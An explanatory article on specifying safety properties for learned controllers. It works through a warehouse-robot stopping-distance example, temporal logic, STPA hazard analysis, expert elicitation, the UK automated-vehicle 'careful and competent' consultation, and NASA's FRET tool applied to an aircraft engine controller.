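# Specifying safety properties for learned controllers with stakeholders and domain experts

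## What a safety specification for a learned controller contains

A controller is the part of a machine that determines what the machine does next, such as a thermostat or the software that steers a car or delivery robot. Most controllers follow rules that an engineer wrote. A learned controller follows a rule produced by training, in which a program adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network's outputs score well on examples or in simulation.

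A safety specification states what a learned controller must never do, precisely enough that two engineers with the same recording would agree on whether it happened. It also states the assumptions made about the environment. Much of the knowledge needed to write it lies outside the team that trains the network, with stakeholders and especially domain experts. Stakeholders are the people who build, operate, regulate, use or are affected by the system, and domain experts are those among them with technical or practical knowledge of the setting. For example, a warehouse foreman may know something the training team does not, such as that pickers step backwards out of the aisles.

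### The control loop

Every controller works in a loop. Sensors measure something about the world, the controller turns the measurements into a command, motors and brakes carry out the command, and the world responds. The sensors then measure the result. For example, a robot might carry crates along warehouse aisles where people also walk. Its laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object, and its controller sets an acceleration and a steering angle. The robot moves, and the people also move according to their own plans. The robot responds to each change in the world after a short delay.

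In a hand-written controller, an engineer can read the line that tells the robot to brake below a certain distance and argue from it to the robot's behaviour, but a neural network has no such line. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) observes that neural components typically come with no specification of their own, even where a precise one exists for the whole vehicle. A learned controller may also keep changing after delivery. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) points out that most conventional processes for defining requirements rely on engineers being able to fix the requirements completely before the system goes into operation. This is not possible for a system that adapts in use.

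One workable approach is to specify the behavior of the control loop and leave out the network's internals. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) did this for ground robots in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*. They proved conditions under which a robot avoids collisions, and these apply to any control algorithm whose choices respect them, however it was produced.

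### Safety and liveness

A safety property is a claim that something bad never happens, such as the robot touching a shelf. A liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens, such as the robot reaching the packing station. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced the pair. Lamport later recalled that he was generalising Robert Floyd's work on programs that finish. Floyd had proved that a program's answers are right if it stops, and that it does stop. Few multiprocess programs are supposed to stop, so Lamport needed broader versions of both claims.

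The two claims differ in what evidence can refute them. A recording of the robot hitting a shelf refutes the first, whatever the robot does afterwards. No finite recording can refute the second, because the robot might still arrive after the recording ends. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) restates Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider's exact version of this distinction. When a run violates a safety property, some finite opening stretch is enough to establish the violation, whereas any finite stretch can continue in a way that satisfies a liveness property. The paper also re-proves their theorem that every property is the combination of one safety property and one liveness property. "Reach the packing station without touching a shelf" can therefore be split into these two parts, as can any more complicated requirement on a single run.

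Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "Reach the station within five minutes" is technically a safety property because a five-minute recording is enough to show whether it was met. Engineers in industry use the term more loosely. Sogokon and colleagues list reaching a target state, meeting strict deadlines and the absence of oscillation among the requirements that engineers treat as safety-critical. One of their examples is a drill string that breaks if the bit keeps sticking and slipping. When an expert calls something a safety requirement, it therefore helps to ask whether a finite recording could show a breach. Hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system can cause harm, determines which bad events the specification should cover.

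A safety specification should include liveness because a robot that never leaves its charging bay satisfies every rule about collisions. Mitsch and colleagues proved that their safe robots could still reach a waypoint and cross an intersection. For the intersection, they had to assume that the other vehicle keeps moving at some minimum speed, because no robot can cross if that vehicle blocks the way forever. A specification can't reasonably require a robot to cross in that case.

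### Always, eventually, until

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about time. Three of its operators carry most of the weight:

| Operator | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always | □ p | □ (d ≥ 0.5): the distance d is at least 0.5 m at every moment |
| eventually | ◇ p | ◇ at_station: at some moment the robot is at the station |
| until | p U q | braking U stopped: the robot brakes at every moment until it has stopped, and it does stop |

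The operators can be nested, and their order matters. □◇ at_charger means that the robot keeps returning to its charger, while ◇□ at_charger means that it eventually stays there permanently. Some versions of the language add time limits, so ◇[0,300] at_station requires arrival at the station within 300 seconds. To require that a vehicle reach its target in time and stay safe on the way, a specification joins an "eventually" formula and an "always" formula with "and".

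A formula like □ (d ≥ 0.5) is either true or false of a given recording. Engineers often want to know by how much the recording satisfies or violates the formula, so they compute its robustness, a signed margin. If the scanner reports distances of 2.1, 1.4, 0.8, 0.7 and 1.2 m, subtracting 0.5 from each gives 1.6, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.7. "Always" takes the smallest of these, so the robustness is 0.2 m, and the robot kept the rule with 20 cm to spare. If the fourth distance had been 0.4 m, the robustness would have been −0.1 m and the robot would have broken the rule. "Eventually" takes the largest value instead. Sogokon and colleagues mention robustness as a way to handle comfort and performance rules, which a vehicle may violate slightly without endangering anyone.

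The margin covers only the moments the scanner sampled. If a robot and a person approach each other at a combined 3.1 m/s, the gap shrinks by 0.62 m between readings 0.2 s apart, which is more than the half metre the rule requires.

### Requirement, domain assumption, specification

The property □ (d ≥ 0.5) concerns both a robot and a person, but the controller commands only the robot. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson built their 1997 paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* around this gap. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* condenses their definitions of three kinds of statement. A requirement, R, expresses what the customer wants to be true of the world because of the machine. A domain assumption, K, describes the world as it is with or without the machine. A specification, S, supports the requirement and can be implemented directly by the machine. S and K together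 must imply R. A document loosely called a safety specification usually contains all three, and it is incomplete if any one is missing. According to Zave, this framework makes it possible to say exactly when the work on requirements is finished.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) works through the example of a turnstile at a zoo entrance. The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments. A program can't enforce this requirement directly, because the computer receives no signal when a visitor enters. It receives signals when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can send signals to lock and unlock the barrier. However, pushes and entries strictly alternate, so the number of pushes bounds the number of entries, and nobody can push a locked barrier. Given these two facts about the turnstile, a program can meet the requirement by counting coins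 and pushes and locking the barrier at the right moments.

The same paper gives rules for when a statement counts as a specification. It may mention only things that the machine shares with the world, constrain only what the machine controls, and depend only on what has already happened. The zoo's other wish, that visitors who have paid should be able to get in, falls well short of these rules, because other visitors may block the queue, the police may have put up a cordon, or the visitor may be unable to push. Read strictly, the wish is impossible to implement, so Jackson and Zave weaken it to a promise that the machine will not prevent entry.

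For the warehouse robot, R concerns the distance between the robot and a person. K includes people's walking speed, the robot's braking performance on that floor and the scanner's range. S requires the controller to command full braking whenever the measured distance falls below a set threshold. If someone runs or the floor is wet, R can fail even though the controller satisfies S perfectly. The failure comes from a wrong assumption in K, so more training on the same assumptions will not fix it.

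### Verification and validation

Verification means checking whether the system meets its written specification, while validation means checking whether that specification matches what people want and need. A mathematical proof can verify the system but does not help validate the specification.

Sogokon and colleagues describe a project that checked an uncrewed aircraft against formal versions of a few of the rules of the air, such as the rule that two aircraft meeting head-on must each turn right. They note that the result depended on the formulas matching what the rules mean and on the model matching the actual aircraft. Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own method. A proof covers every behaviour of the model, including infinitely many that no test could reach, but it cannot show that the model is realistic. In the terms above, a theorem prover can check that S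 and K imply R, but someone has to measure whether K is true, and only the stakeholders can decide whether R is right.

### How far away must the robot start to stop?

Suppose the robot drives at 1.5 m/s. Its controller needs up to 0.2 s to respond to a change, and its brakes take at least 2 m/s off its speed every second. People walk at up to 1.6 m/s. The safety team wants to keep 0.5 m between the robot and anyone in the aisle. In the worst case the person walks straight at the robot, and four distances add up:

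- During the reaction time the two approach each other at 1.5 + 1.6 = 3.1 m/s for 0.2 s, which uses up 0.62 m.
- The robot then needs 1.5² / (2 × 2) = 0.56 m to brake to a standstill.
- Braking takes 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 s, and in that time the person covers 1.6 × 0.75 = 1.20 m.
- The margin itself is 0.50 m.

The robot must therefore start to stop when the person is about 2.88 m away. The sum follows a general condition from Mitsch and colleagues,

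d > v²/2b + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + V)),

where v is the robot's speed, b its braking power, V the top speed of the person, ε the reaction time and A the most the robot may still be speeding up during that time. The figures above take A as zero. If the robot might still be accelerating at 1 m/s² when the person appears, the answer rises to 3.22 m. Their condition guarantees only that the moving robot and the person do not touch, so the half-metre comes on top. They proved it for curved paths as well as straight ones, and for all values of the symbols at once. They also treat both parties as points, so a real robot has to measure from its outermost edge.

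The person and the robot together cover 2.38 m before the robot stops, and the person covers 1.52 m of that. The person's speed is therefore the most influential number in the calculation, and a domain expert is more likely to know it than a programmer. If the foreman says that staff sometimes jog at 3 m/s towards the end of a shift, the stopping distance grows from 2.88 m to 4.21 m.

The encounter then runs as follows, with a person who never slows down:

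| Time (s) | Robot speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | Distance minus 0.5 (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 1.5 | 2.88 | 2.38 |
| 0.20 | 1.5 | 2.26 | 1.76 |
| 0.40 | 1.1 | 1.68 | 1.18 |
| 0.60 | 0.7 | 1.18 | 0.68 |
| 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 0.95 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1.20 | 0.0 | 0.10 | −0.40 |

The robot did everything right, but □ (d ≥ 0.5) is still false, with a robustness of −0.40 m. A more cautious controller would not help. If the robot stops earlier, the person walks further before reaching it. Retreating also fails if the robot's top speed is 1.5 m/s, because a person walking at 1.6 m/s catches up, and a shelf eventually blocks the robot's way. Like the zoo's second wish, "the distance is never below 0.5 m" constrains something that the machine does not control.

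So the team has to add words. The requirement becomes "while the robot is moving, the distance is never below 0.5 m", or

□ (moving → d ≥ 0.5),

and the robot in the table just meets it. Mitsch and colleagues use the same construction, with zero in place of the half-metre, under the name passive safety: any collision happens because something ran into a robot that had already stopped.

A robot that obeys the added words may still stop in a doorway or just behind a blind corner, where someone pushing a loaded cart cannot avoid it. A stricter notion, passive friendly safety, makes the robot leave others enough room to react and brake. If people need half a second to react and then slow down at 2 m/s² (figures chosen only for illustration), this adds 1.44 m, so the robot must start braking at 4.32 m. The stricter rule also needs a larger K, because the team now assumes that people notice the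 robot and try to stop. The same difficulty arises with cars. Sogokon and colleagues report the criticism that responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of driving rules proposed by the driver-assistance company Mobileye, keeps a car from causing accidents but not from having them. No calculation can decide between these versions, because they divide responsibility differently between the machine and the people around it. The choice belongs to the people who will share the aisle with the robot as well as to its makers.

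Even the weaker rule can stop the robot for long periods. With an acceleration of 1 m/s², the same condition lets a stationary robot start moving only when the nearest person is more than 1.01 m away. In a packing area where somebody is always closer than that, a stopped robot would never move again but would still satisfy the safety rule. Only checking a liveness requirement would detect the problem.

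### Where the goal is written down

A team can write the same safety goal in three places, and the versions may differ. One is a formula such as □ (moving → d ≥ 0.5), which applies to every behaviour that the model allows and which engineers can try to prove or use to score recordings. Another is the training objective or dataset, which might include a penalty for each moment the robot moves with someone within half a metre, or recorded drives by operators who kept their distance. This version influences what the controller learns but forbids nothing, so the controller may still pass close to people occasionally if the reward for faster deliveries outweighs the penalty.

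The third place is a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks the robot's behavior as it runs. Mitsch and colleagues describe how to derive one from a verified model with a method called ModelPlex. Their monitor always lets the controller brake, but it allows acceleration or a new curve only while the distance exceeds the result of the stopping formula. It also checks part of K by comparing the measured speed of obstacles with the assumed maximum. If either check fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe action such as stopping. It can check a command without access to the reasoning behind it, so it is suitable for a neural network.

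A monitor observes only one run, up to the present moment, so it can catch a breach of a safety property as it happens but can never establish that a liveness property has failed. For the warehouse robot, catching the breach as it happens is too late, because a moving robot that first reacts at 0.5 m cannot keep the margin. To protect R, the monitor has to enforce S, the rule about braking at 2.88 m, and this protection is only as reliable as the values for walking speed and braking power used to calculate that distance.

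## Finding the hazards and the people who know them

A team cannot write "the robot must be safe" as a formula. It first needs a list of events that must not happen and numbers such as how fast people move through the aisles. Hazard analysis produces the list. Elicitation, which means finding out from people and documents what a system must and must not do, supplies the numbers and often corrects the list.

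Formal methods give little help at this stage. Krause, Hesketh and Robertson (1997), in *Reliable and accountable system design*, observed that guides to formal languages start from a specification and don't explain how engineers find out what to specify. They also noted that faults from early in a project often surface only near the end, when they cost the most to correct.

### From losses to constraints

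System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains it step by step. Older methods, such as fault tree analysis, trace an accident back through a chain of failures. STPA treats safety as a control problem, so it also covers accidents in which every component works as designed. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose software worked as designed but disabled the thrusters while the craft was still in the air, because its internal record of the craft's state was wrong. Similarly, a neural network trained only on walking people may brake too late for a runner even though no part of it has broken.

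The analysis starts with losses. Leveson and Thomas suggest asking each group of stakeholders what it values and turning every answer into a loss. In the warehouse, the losses might be injury to a person (L-1), damage to goods (L-2) and an order that does not arrive (L-3). A loss should not mention a cause such as brake failure, because that would narrow the search from the start.

The next step is to name the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are as unfavourable as they can be. For the robot, the list could read:

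- H-1: The robot moves within 0.5 m of a person (L-1).
- H-2: The robot drops part of its load (L-1, L-2).
- H-3: The robot stands in an escape route during an alarm (L-1).
- H-4: The robot does not deliver its crate (L-3).

The list leaves out "A person runs in the aisle" because the designers do not control it. Similarly, in the handbook's nuclear plant example, engineers can control the release of radioactive material but not the wind. The list also leaves out "The robot drives unsafely" because it is supposed to define "unsafe". Leveson and Thomas advise grouping the hazards if there are more than about seven to ten. H-4 is a liveness failure, and it belongs on the list because STPA covers any loss that a stakeholder finds unacceptable.

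Negating each hazard gives a constraint. H-1 becomes "the robot must not move within 0.5 m of a person", which is the formula □ (moving → d ≥ 0.5) in words. Another constraint covers the case where the hazard occurs anyway. If a person comes within 0.5 m of the moving robot, the robot must detect this and stop.

The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and which information comes back. In the warehouse, a shift supervisor directs the fleet software, the fleet software sends jobs to the robot's controller, and the controller commands the motors and brakes. For each controller, the analyst lists its responsibilities, the information it needs to meet them, and the signal that carries that information. On an aircraft, for example, a brake unit that must respond to skids needs wheel speeds to detect them. In the warehouse, the same exercise may show that the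 robot receives no signal that a shift is about to end. The analyst does not assume that commands are obeyed, and later steps examine what happens when they aren't.

### Four ways a brake command can cause harm

The central step of STPA examines each command in the diagram. Leveson and Thomas call a command an unsafe control action if it leads to a hazard in a particular context, and they distinguish four kinds. Their main example is an aircraft's automatic brake. It may fail to brake after landing, brake during a normal takeoff, start braking too late after touchdown, or stop braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. The robot's brake command can go wrong in the same four ways:

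| Kind | Unsafe control action | Constraint on the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The robot drives towards a person inside the stopping distance and the controller never commands braking (H-1) | Command full braking whenever the robot is moving and a person is inside the stopping distance |
| Given | The controller commands full braking with loose crates on board and nobody near (H-2) | Do not command full braking with a loose load unless a person is inside the stopping distance |
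| Wrong time or order | The controller commands braking 0.5 s after a person comes inside the stopping distance (H-1) | Command braking early enough for the brakes to act within 0.2 s |
| Wrong duration | The controller releases the brake before the robot has stopped (H-1), or holds it in an escape route after an alarm (H-3) | Hold the brake until standstill, and clear the escape route when the alarm sounds |

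Each entry must state the context in which the command is harmful. A brake command can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another, and a command that was always harmful would be left out of the design. The context must also describe the real state of the world. For example, "brakes during a normal takeoff" is correct, but "brakes because it misidentifies the takeoff as a landing" describes a cause. For a learned controller, describing the real state lets a tester check commands against a recording without having to interpret the network.

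Leveson and Thomas say that the list of four kinds of unsafe command is provably complete. That claim doesn't extend to the contexts in which a command is unsafe, so an analyst could still overlook loose crates, which someone who loads the robot would probably think of. The method also leaves some numbers blank. Several constraints in the aircraft example require braking "within TBD seconds" of touchdown or at a minimum rate of "TBD", and analysts need to ask a domain expert for the missing figures.

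In the last step, the analyst asks why an unsafe command might occur, or why a correct command might have no effect. In one aircraft scenario, the wheel speed briefly reads zero while the anti-skid system is working, so the brake unit treats the aircraft as stationary and does not brake. For the robot, a dirty scanner window could hide a person, and worn pads could weaken the braking that follows a correct command. The analyst can also look for flaws in a hand-written decision rule, but with a neural network, the analyst has to ask whether the training data contained the situation.

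An entry stays in the table even if a safeguard exists, because STPA assumes the worst case, in which nobody reaches the emergency stop button in time.

### Whom to ask, and for what

Operators know how people work, which may differ from the written procedure. In the warehouse, the operators are the pickers, loaders and foreman. They can report that people step backwards out of the aisles, or that the top crate is often loose on a Friday. Maintainers know how the equipment fails, including how quickly dust covers the scanner, how much braking power is left just before a service, and which warning lights everyone ignores. The braking figure of 2 m/s² in the stopping calculation should come from the maintainers, because the figure in a brochure is for new brakes.

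People who never operate the robot can still be hurt by it. Visiting drivers, cleaners on the night shift and a picker who uses a wheelchair may each describe a harm the operators haven't encountered. Regulators supply limits the team can't negotiate, such as a maximum speed near people or a duty to keep exits clear. Machine-learning engineers can say what the system can sense. If the scanner can't distinguish a person from a stack of boxes, the team can't turn a rule that depends on the difference into a specification for the controller, and must either add a sensor or write a rule that treats both alike.

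Asking several groups also tests assumptions that seem harmless. *Verification of deciding requirements*, by Gleirscher and Calinescu, describes how to derive safety controllers for robots that work alongside people. The method takes a log of known hazards as input and assumes that the trained operator "behaves within reasonable limits". Floor staff may know that reasonable people sometimes run in a warehouse, while an engineer may assume that they never do.

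Suppose they say that people run at about 3 m/s at shift change, not the 1.6 m/s assumed in the stopping calculation. The robot and runner then approach each other at 4.5 m/s, so they close 0.90 m during the reaction time instead of 0.62 m. While the robot brakes, the runner covers 2.25 m instead of 1.20 m. This raises the stopping distance from 2.88 m to 4.21 m. Every extra metre per second of human speed adds 0.95 m, because the person keeps moving for the 0.95 s that the robot needs to react and stop.

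If nobody had asked, the robot would have begun to stop when a person was 2.88 m away. A runner who did not slow down would have come within the half-metre margin while the robot was still moving at almost 0.8 m/s, and would have reached the robot about 0.7 s after crossing the 2.88 m line, while it was still moving at about 0.5 m/s. A monitor that used the old 2.88 m threshold would have reported no fault in the controller's braking.

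The staff's answer also includes a time of day, so the team has more than one remedy. The robot can use the 4.21 m threshold all day, but it will stop more often. It can keep the 2.88 m threshold at shift change if it slows to about 0.92 m/s, because a slower robot needs less time to stop. Or the warehouse can park its robots for ten minutes at shift change. The last two options require a signal that the shift is ending, which the control structure may not yet include.

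### What people leave out of an interview

The foreman in this example mentioned the running, but in a real interview he might not have, because everyone he works with already knows about it. Alessio Ferrari, Paola Spoletini and Stefania Gnesi studied this problem in 34 interviews between customers and analysts (*Ambiguity and tacit knowledge in requirements elicitation interviews*, 2016). They use "tacit knowledge" for anything the customer knows but does not pass on, whatever the reason. They distinguish between statements the analyst can't make sense of, statements with several plausible meanings, and cases where the analyst settles on the wrong meaning. A wrong reading is especially hard to catch if it sounds sensible, because neither person has a reason to ask about it.

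More surprisingly, they also found that ambiguity can help. When an analyst notices that a statement is unclear and asks about it, the answer often brings out knowledge the customer hadn't thought to mention. Suppose the foreman says "people keep clear of the robot". He may mean that pickers step aside when they see it coming. The analyst may take it to mean that nobody enters an aisle while the robot is there, and write that down as a domain assumption. Asking "what do they do if they're carrying something?" would expose the difference and might reveal the backward steps as well.

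Asking when someone last came round a corner fast is more likely to draw out such details than asking whether people run, because it prompts a memory rather than the official rule. Interviewers can also base questions on the four kinds of unsafe control action. One of these, which few would think of unprompted, is when it would be wrong for the robot to brake. It also helps to repeat an answer in different words or as a number, as in "so nobody moves faster than 1.6 m/s?"

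A computer can do part of this repetition. Krause and colleagues describe Attempto, a program that accepts requirements in a restricted form of English. In one example, a customer enters a card and a code at a cash machine, and the machine rejects the card "if it is not valid". Attempto interpreted "it" as the code and printed a paraphrase that made this explicit, so a user who meant the card could correct it. The paraphrase can reveal only misreadings of what someone wrote, so it doesn't help find facts that nobody mentioned.

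Krause and colleagues also report the view that requirements emerge from discussion rather than existing in finished form beforehand. If so, no single round of interviews can be complete. The foreman, for example, may form an opinion about robots stopping in doorways only after seeing one do it.

### From the whole robot to its trained parts

Interviews and hazard analysis produce requirements for the whole machine, and engineers then have to derive requirements on the person detector for the team that trains it. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) surveys how engineers do this and finds little work that derives component requirements systematically or keeps them traceable to the system requirements.

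The University of York, where Shahbeigi and Hawkins work, has published guidance for each side of this divide. The eight-stage SACE process covers the safety of a whole autonomous system and assigns requirements to its components. The six-stage AMLAS process then covers a component built with machine learning. According to Shahbeigi and Hawkins, neither explains in detail how to structure a good safety requirement for such a component, judge one, or show where it came from. They also discuss a proposal by Husen and colleagues that combines six modelling techniques, including STPA, and links their elements in a matrix, which records that two elements are related but not why.

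Shahbeigi and Hawkins suggest attaching a satisfaction argument to each link. This is a written explanation of why meeting the lower requirement is enough to meet the higher one. Suppose the warehouse robot's detector reports a person only after three successive readings taken 0.2 s apart. Between the first reading and the report, a runner and the robot close 4.5 × 0.4 = 1.80 m. The robot has to brake at 4.21 m, so its detector must pick up a runner at 6.01 m. If people only walked, at 1.6 m/s, 4.12 m would be enough. If the argument gives the floor staff's estimate as its source, an engineer who later learns that people run faster can see which detector requirement has to change. A bare link between "do not touch people" and "detect people at 6 m" would not show this.

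The survey also shows that a component requirement depends on words that experts may use inconsistently. It cites an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, only 81% of the second labels agreed with the first. Labelling web pages differs from spotting people in an aisle, but a detector's training labels also come from human judgment. Someone has to decide whether a picker on a ladder or a driver inside a forklift counts as a person the robot must avoid, and should tell whoever labels the images. This is one reason Shahbeigi and Hawkins want domain experts involved throughout development, including in the choice of training data.

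### A public consultation on "careful and competent" driving

Vehicles on public roads affect millions of people, too many for any analyst to interview. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the British government to write a Statement of Safety Principles, which ministers will use when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely enough to go on the road. Under the Act, the principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The Act leaves the government to work out what careful and competent driving consists of.

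The government asked the public 39 questions between June and September 2025. They covered how the principles would be used before and after a vehicle goes on the road, the characteristics of careful and competent driving, the case for a higher standard, fairness between road users, and the evidence for measuring safety. The Department for Transport's summary, *Automated vehicles* (2026), records 80 replies, 65 of them from organisations, including 11 safety and road user groups, 9 insurers and 7 vehicle developers or manufacturers. No disability group or academic institution replied.

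Fifty-one respondents answered a question about people with protected characteristics, such as age, race or disability, and most doubted whether automated vehicles would perceive everyone properly. Several asked whether a vehicle would recognise wheelchair users or people with guide dogs. None of these answers came from an organisation of disabled people, so the exercise identified a possible harm without input from the group best placed to describe it. Some respondents consulted more widely before they wrote. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) wrote its *Response to Department for Transport* after discussions with its road safety committee and a working group on automated vehicles.

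People mostly described careful and competent driving in terms of behaviour, such as smooth control, anticipating hazards and taking particular care around vulnerable road users. A few objected that the phrase has no objective meaning and that case law provides no absolute standard. Opinions divided more sharply over whether the standard was high enough. Critics argued that adopting it meant accepting the present number of deaths, and that it was too low for machines that do not get tired. Supporters thought it realistic and pointed out that the average driver does not meet it. Opponents of a higher standard expected it to raise costs and delay the technology, and one respondent feared that vehicles would be so cautious that they would annoy everyone else.

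Some wanted numerical targets, such as requiring vehicles to beat the 1.6 s that courts consider a reasonable time for a human driver to perceive and respond. A car at 30 mph covers about 21 m in that time, so engineers would have a requirement they could test. Others suggested a target such as being ten times safer than human drivers.

This disagreement had come up before. In an earlier exercise described in the Department for Transport's consultation paper, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), 56% of respondents favoured a competent and careful standard and 39% opposed it. The paper also reports on six public workshops, carried out by DG Cities, Reed Mobility and DJS Research according to the insurance brokers' association, BIBA (2026). Participants gave the standard moderate support, and more once they understood that it was above the level of average driving, but they often found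 the wording ambiguous.

The draft statement, published on 17 June 2026, sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers and adds ten behaviour-based principles. For example, vehicles should obey traffic law, respond to hazards proactively, behave predictably and operate only within their design limits. Under the tenth principle, which is directly relevant to trained systems, any human driving data used to judge a vehicle's safety should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. The Department for Transport rejected a numerical target for now because Britain has too few self-driving vehicles to produce meaningful statistics, and because collision figures arrive only after ministers have had to decide.

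That reasoning explains why the draft has no collision target, but two engineers with the same recording could still disagree about whether a vehicle responded "proactively". A behavioural standard can be more definite. The Dutch vehicle authority, considering how to assess automated lane-keeping, defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the national driving examiners' training programme. Engineers could at least record the driving of people who meet that definition.

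In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the technology trade body techUK supports the draft standard and the use of behaviours but asks for further guidance on applying them. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne report their law firm's objection to the draft's wording, that being "considerate around" vulnerable road users sounds weaker than the standard it is meant to express.

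The consultation ran until 9 September 2026 (Burges Salmon, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, 2026). The government still has to analyse the responses, and Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect. The Department for Transport expects the wider regulatory framework to be in place in the second half of 2027. Meanwhile, Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying passengers in self-driving taxis in London on 3 September 2026, with a licensed safety driver behind the wheel (Anthony Gold, *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?*, 2026).

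## Making plain-language requirements precise with domain experts

Interviews, hazard analyses and consultations produce sentences in ordinary language, and some words in those sentences, such as "proactively" in the British draft standard, mean different things to different readers. Formalisation replaces each sentence with a statement that has one exact meaning. A logician can't do this alone, because only the domain experts know what the sentence was supposed to mean. Few of those experts, however, can check a formula.

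One way to make plain-language requirements precise is to write them in a restricted form of English that people can read and a program can translate into temporal logic. Researchers at Maynooth University in Ireland tried this with aerospace engineers who were designing a controller for an aircraft engine. They published the original requirements, the test cases and the finished formulas, so anyone can compare the formulas with the requirements.

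### FRET's restricted English

The Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) is a free program developed at NASA's Ames Research Center. Its users write requirements in a language called FRETish, in which every sentence has the same fields in nearly the same order. A rule for the warehouse robot might read: "In delivery mode, upon person_near the robot shall within 0.2 seconds satisfy braking."

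| Field | What it states | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The modes of operation in which the rule applies | In delivery mode |
| Condition | The event that triggers the rule | upon person_near |
| Component | The part of the system that must obey | the robot |
| Timing | When the response must hold | within 0.2 seconds |
| Response | What must be true | satisfy braking |

Only the component, the word "shall" and the response are required. The timing field has ten options, including "immediately", "always", "never", "eventually", "until" and "for" a number of seconds. The condition and the response are expressions that are true or false at each moment, such as d >= 0.5. The half-metre rule from the stopping calculation becomes "The robot shall always satisfy (moving => d >= 0.5)", where => means "implies" in FRETish.

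The options chosen for scope, condition and timing determine the template, and FRET fills in the names to produce the formula. The original language had 8 × 2 × 10 = 160 templates. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) raised the number to 560, mainly by letting users attach probabilities.

FRET shows the formula alongside an explanation in words and a diagram of when the requirement applies, what starts it and what ends it. An expert who can't read the formula can still say if the diagram is wrong. FRET can also turn a requirement into a runtime monitor, or into a check on a design drawn in Simulink, a graphical program that many control engineers use.

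### Ten months of meetings about an engine

*FRETting about Requirements* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2021) describes a project on software that controls the thrust of a civil turbofan engine and keeps pressures and shaft speeds within safe limits. The software must also detect surge and stall, in which the airflow through the compressor breaks down, and switch to a mode that prevents them. The project's partner, United Technologies Research Center in Ireland, supplied a Simulink design, 14 requirements in English and 20 test cases.

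The two teams met for an hour each month over ten months, with extra meetings when necessary. The engineers reviewed the FRETish version of their own requirements and explained what they had meant. They already knew other formal tools, so they learned FRET quickly. *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the same project, describes a cycle in which the teams discuss the English requirements, write them in FRETish, and return to the discussion if detail is still missing. It explains that the teams did not start with temporal logic because the engineers would have had to learn its intricacies first, and because formal methods specialists tend to formalise too much too early.

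Twelve of the 14 requirements combine the same few phrases. Each specifies one of three kinds of problem (sensor faults, mechanical fatigue, or unlikely events such as an abrupt change in outside air pressure), whether the pilot is changing the thrust, and whether "control objectives" or "operating limit objectives" must be met. These choices give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, with one requirement for each. The other two requirements concern switching into and out of the surge and stall mode.

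### How one requirement became three

The first requirement, UC5_R_1, begins: "Under sensor faults, while tracking pilot commands, control objectives shall be satisfied". It then gives three examples of control objectives. The researchers first translated it almost word for word:

`if (sensorfaults & trackingPilotCommands) Controller shall satisfy controlObjectives`

FRET accepts this sentence and produces a formula from it, but each of the three names is only a placeholder that is either true or false. Nobody has yet said what makes it true. The translation is useful because it turns every vague phrase into a visible gap, and each gap is a question for the next meeting. The researchers filled the gaps from the test cases and from the engineers' answers:

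| Phrase | Question it raises | Answer | In the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor faults | How wrong must a reading be? | It is off by R from its nominal value, or missing | above nominalValue + R, below nominalValue − R, or null |
| Tracking pilot commands | Which signals show this? | The pilot's input sets a new thrust V2 while the engine still delivers V1 | pilotInput => setThrust = V2, and observedThrust = V1 |
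| Control objectives | Which ones? | Settling time, overshoot and steady-state error | for example, settlingTime <= settlingTimeMax |
| (no phrase) | When does the duty start and stop? | It starts when the reference and observed values differ by more than E, and stops when they differ by less than e | when diff > E, until diff < e |

The original requirement introduced settling time, overshoot and steady-state error with "e.g.", which suggests that there are other control objectives. The engineers corrected this when asked, saying that no others mattered for this controller. If a pilot raises the thrust from 60% to 80%, settling time is how long the engine takes to reach and stay close to 80%, overshoot is how far it goes past 80%, and steady-state error is the gap that remains at the end.

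Half of the 14 requirements use the phrase "tracking pilot commands", but none defines it. The test cases describe the situation as thrust changing from V1 to V2 while the pilot's input changes from A1 to A2. It emerged in the meetings that V and A were interchangeable, so two symbols were enough instead of four. Farrell and colleagues comment that an ambiguous phrase can have a very precise meaning that its writers lost while drafting.

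The English version did not include the start and stop conditions. Without them, two engineers with the same recording could disagree about the settling time because they might start timing at different moments. All 28 of the project's detailed requirements contain an "until" clause of this kind, and finding the right one took some of the longest discussions.

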